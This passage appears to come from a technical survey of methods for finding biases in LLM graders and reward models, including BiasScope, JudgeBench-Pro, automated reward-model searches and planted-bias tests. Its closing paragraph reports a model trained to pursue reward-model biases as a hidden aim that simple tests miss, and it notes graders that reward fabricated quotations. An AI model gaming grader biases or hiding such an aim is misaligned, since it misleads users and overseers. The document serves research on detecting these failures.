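| Automated discovery | Attributes that nobody listed | Often tens of thousands per grader | Attributes that the search never proposes |

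Regression costs almost nothing once the grades exist, so it is a good way to choose which attributes to edit. Every other cost in the table is for one set of grading conditions, so checking three grader versions with four prompts each multiplies that cost by 12.

### Combinations of attributes

Testing 20 attributes one at a time, where each is either present or absent, takes 20 edits per answer. There are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs of attributes and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations in all. Grading 300 answers in their original form, with each single edit, and with each pair of edits takes 300 × 211 = 63,300 calls. Grading them in every combination would take about 315 million calls.

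Combinations matter when attributes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = (score with both) − (score with A only) − (score with B only) + (score with neither)

Testing one edit at a time can easily miss an interaction between features. Suppose a grader adds 0.5 points only when an answer has both headings and a citation. If 10% of the test answers contain a citation, adding headings raises the average score by 0.05 points. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point, reliably detecting that shift takes about 3,100 pairs. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges* notes that it is unclear how far biases add up when several act at once.

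An attribute's effect also depends on the subject of the question, as it did with the extremist label, and the subject can change which of two cues has the larger effect. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a note that most reviewers disliked an answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and by 1.03 on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions. "Citation needed" marks lowered them by 0.42 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.25 on PubMedQA.

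Another design needs fewer graded answers. It gives each answer a random selection of the 20 attributes and estimates all the effects together by regression, so each graded answer contributes to all 20 estimates. This works well for labels and notes, which are easy to combine, but less well for rewrites, because a second rewrite may undo the first.

### BiasScope

Many methods still start from a fixed list. *BiasReducer* (2026), which corrects biases in reward models, uses seven predefined attributes. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, instead had a teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, search for biases in a grader. The search starts with a library of seven known biases and runs in rounds:

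1. The teacher takes pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench and rewrites the worse answer in each, adding a bias chosen at random from the library.
2. The grader judges the pairs and explains its verdicts. Wherever it chose the worse answer, it then has to explain its reasoning in more depth, which tends to expose further errors.
3. The teacher reads the explanations, names a possible bias behind each mistake, and merges names that mean much the same thing.
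4. To validate a new candidate, the teacher adds that bias to the worse answer in all 620 pairs of JudgeBench. If the grader's error rate is higher than on the unedited pairs, the candidate joins the library.

The search ends when a round adds nothing new, or after four rounds. For Qwen3-8B, just judging the RewardBench pairs four times and validating the successful candidates takes roughly 23,000 verdicts.

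Lai and colleagues applied this to seven open-weight graders with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They validated 14 to 48 biases per grader, with the fewest in Qwen3-8B and the most in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The edits raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

The number of biases found depends on the search as well as the grader. Lai and colleagues found 12 biases in Mistral-7B in a single round on a quarter of RM-Bench, and 27 with the whole benchmark. Some validated biases also overlap. The 14 for Qwen3-8B include both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as length bias, which was in the library from the start.

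#### Chance findings

A candidate passes if the error rate increases at all. An edit with no real effect would still change some verdicts in each direction, so it would pass almost half the time.

One candidate for Qwen3-8B was "moral licensing", the tendency to excuse bad behaviour after good behaviour. It passed with an error rate of 37.1% against 36.7% on the unedited pairs, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. In the third and fourth rounds, the rate on the unedited pairs was also 37.1%, so the same result would have failed.

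Most of the other candidates look sturdier. If an edit changes 15% of verdicts at random, the standard error of the change in the error rate is about 1.6 points. Twelve of the 14 biases raised the rate by at least 3.8 points. (The 15% is an assumption. An exact McNemar test would need the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.)

The 6.9-point average is probably too high because it leaves out rejected candidates and uses the same pairs that decided which candidates to accept. Measuring the accepted biases on new pairs would remove this problem, and Holm's correction would limit false alarms.

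#### What the edits changed

Rewriting a wrong answer can accidentally make it right, in which case a grader is correct to prefer it. Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, check the edits for three of the biases. The share of pairs in which both answers reached the same result rose from 6.6% before editing to 8.5% after. This 1.9-point increase is too small to explain the average rise in errors, but it is larger than the whole effect of moral licensing. Edits for the other biases may also have this problem more often.

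There was no paraphrase baseline either, so some of the added errors could come from better writing rather than from the named bias. The teacher is a larger model than any of the graders, and its rewrites may read better than the originals.

Length is another possible cause. On RewardBench, the edits lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's worse answers from 183 to 241 tokens on average and raised its error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral-7B, the rate went from 34.7% to 54.7% after editing, then fell to 36.1% after cutting. Cutting removed about nine tenths of the increase, but they conclude that length isn't the main cause because some of it remained. Cutting an answer can also remove the added bias or spoil the ending, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from length alone.

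#### The starting library

In another experiment, Lai and colleagues started the library with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round on three graders. Almost all the biases they found concerned things like detail or complexity, and they suggest that social biases largely don't affect the graders. The search can't support that conclusion, because it tests only the biases that the teacher proposes. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three graders, did mark answers down for the extremist label in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

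### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used the edits to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all, and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders. People then removed 163 in which both answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178.

The 163 removed pairs were 12% of those that Qwen3-32B got wrong, compared with 8.5% in the earlier check of edited pairs. The two checks differed, but one would expect a higher share here because choosing pairs that a grader gets "wrong" also selects flawed pairs. Human review is therefore especially important for a benchmark built this way.

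| Grader | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The biased edits don't explain all of the 25.9-point average increase, because questions that Qwen3-32B fails are likely to be hard for other models even without the edits. Grading the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs would separate the two effects. The results still show that biases first found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model can help build a test that much larger graders fail. All five graders date from 2025 or earlier.

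### Searches for biases in reward models

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a stricter procedure on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. An LLM read sampled answers and their rewards, then proposed attributes that the high-scoring answers shared. A rewriter then produced two versions of each answer, one with the attribute and one without.

A candidate counted as a bias if the reward model preferred the version with the attribute while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version without it. An LLM then suggested variations of the most promising candidates for the next round. The remaining candidates had to pass a test that used three rewriters from different companies and corrected for the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues then tested the final list on new prompts. Of 17 candidates, 10 were significant for both the reward model and Claude.

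Few testers would have thought to list one of the 17 candidates, a preference for triple spaces between words on questions about politics. The search found it by accident. A sampled answer contained a typo, so the LLM proposed spelling errors, which lowered the reward. Later variations were repeated words, then extra spacing (which raised the reward by 0.91), and finally triple spaces.

On questions about invented events, the search also found that the reward model favoured made-up quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then tested fabricated details in general. More worryingly, these raised the reward by 2.52 points, although Claude preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time.

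The procedure can't find a bias that the reward model shares with Claude, because it looks only for disagreements between the two. It also avoids attributes that need major rewriting. What it finds depends on the choice of topics. The reward model strongly preferred lists on requests for how-to guides but not on a broad mix of prompts, so searching only the broad mix would have missed that preference. Wang and colleagues found candidates in only 7 of their 20 topics and say their search was probably not exhaustive.

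*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual edits to filter explanations of only 50 pairs of answers, then derives six possible biases of one reward model from them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to guide a search for its own failures, without a list of attributes. That kind of search finds individual failures, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

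Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied single-token replies in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Because a vocabulary is finite, a tester can score every such reply to a given prompt. Complete coverage is already impractical for two-token replies, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion of them.

### Predicting failures from activations

A tester can look for signs of bias inside the grader instead of searching for more attributes. Xu and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer) as it graded answers with and without their seven cues. At each layer, they found directions that separate the two groups. They trained a linear model on each answer's position along those directions to predict whether a negative cue would lower the score by at least one point.

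They measured the predictor's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random failure than to a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | Three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on activations | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| More complex model on activations | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LLM that reads only the text | not given | 0.63 |

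The more complex model did better on familiar material but had evidently learned details that don't carry over to new subjects.

The linear model was tested on new benchmarks but with seven cues it had already seen, so the result extends coverage to new items but not to new attributes. There is some reason to doubt that the method would work as well for an eighth cue, because the cues share only some of their internal structure. When Xu and colleagues shifted the activations along one cue's direction, the scores moved as that cue would have moved them, but using another cue's direction reduced the effect by half or more.

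An AUC of 0.82 can still mean many false alarms. If a cue affects 50 of 1,000 grades, and the predicted risks for affected and unaffected grades follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 40 of the 50 affected grades would also flag about 310 unaffected ones. That is good enough for choosing which grades to recheck, but not for discarding flagged grades automatically.

The method also needs access to the grader's weights, which rules out most commercial models. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only the grader's output. A separate model examines each verdict and, if it flags a possible bias, sends the grader an analysis so that the grader can re-evaluate the verdict. The separate model's training data also covers only specific types of bias.

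### Bias-bounded evaluation

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* takes a different approach, which is to limit how far a bias can move the published scores, even if nobody knows its cause. Let D be a batch of answers and D′ the same batch after a random edit to one of them. If M gives the published scores, the guarantee is

Pr( ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ) ≤ δ

In words, the edit moves the scores by more than τ with a probability of at most δ. To achieve this, the method estimates Δ, the typical (root-mean-square) change in the raw scores after an edit. It then pulls every score towards a central value, keeping only a fraction α of its distance from the centre, and adds some random noise. If the two steps share the allowed failure probability equally, α must satisfy

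α × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- It applies to one fixed batch of answers and to the kinds of edit used to measure Δ.
- It covers an unknown bias only if its typical effect is no larger than the measured one.
- It requires the true value of Δ, and an estimate from a limited number of edits may be too low.

The second assumption is the hardest to check, since nobody can measure a bias they haven't thought of. The paper's experiments also make it less likely to hold, because they combine the measured sensitivities with a root mean square instead of taking the largest, so even the strongest measured bias can exceed the value used for Δ.

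A more basic drawback of shrinking the scores is that it reduces real differences along with bias. With Δ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, α must be below 0.071, so a 1-point bias and a real 1-point difference between two chatbots both shrink to about 0.07 points. If length bias had put the wrong chatbot first, shrinking alone would leave it there. The noise does not provide the guarantee, because the theorem allows any amount up to a maximum, including almost none.

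The paper reports that the adjusted scores keep a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This shows that the adjustment preserves much of the information in the rankings, but the original rankings contain the biases too. (The size of the guarantee is also uncertain, because the paper gives τ as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in others.)

The method can still help when a fixed threshold turns scores into decisions, but it doesn't make a biased comparison fair.

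### Planting a known bias

None of these methods shows how many biases it missed. A tester can estimate this for a whole test suite by planting biases in a grader and counting how many the suite detects. The simplest way to plant a bias is to put a small program between the grader and the suite that adds a fixed bonus to the score of any answer with a chosen attribute, such as a heading.

Someone other than the suite's designer should choose the attributes and the sizes of the bonuses, and should include some graders with no bonus. A suite that reports a bias in every grader would detect all the planted ones, and only the untouched graders would reveal its false alarms. (The grader's own biases stay in place, so the suite should look for a change from its original results.)

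If the suite detects 17 of 20 planted biases of 0.2 points, its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. Repeating the test with smaller planted biases directly measures the smallest effect the suite can reliably detect.

Wang and colleagues used planted biases to test the first step of their search, in which an LLM proposes attributes. They added random noise to the rewards and changed them for three attributes that a program can recognise: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. The LLM often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the attribute, because that left little to compare. Each setting had only 10 trials, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%.

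The detection rate applies only to biases like the planted ones. A fixed bonus for headings is easier to find than one given only to Polish answers, or only to answers with both headings and a citation. The planted biases should include such conditional bonuses, because a real grader may have them.

Training can give a model a subtler tendency than a program can. Anthropic trained Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a chatbot rather than a grader, to pursue whatever biased reward models favour. Simple tests of its inputs and outputs did not reveal this aim. A feature related to reinforcement learning was active inside the model when it exploited those biases, but Anthropic is unsure whether finding that feature would have led auditors to the aim.
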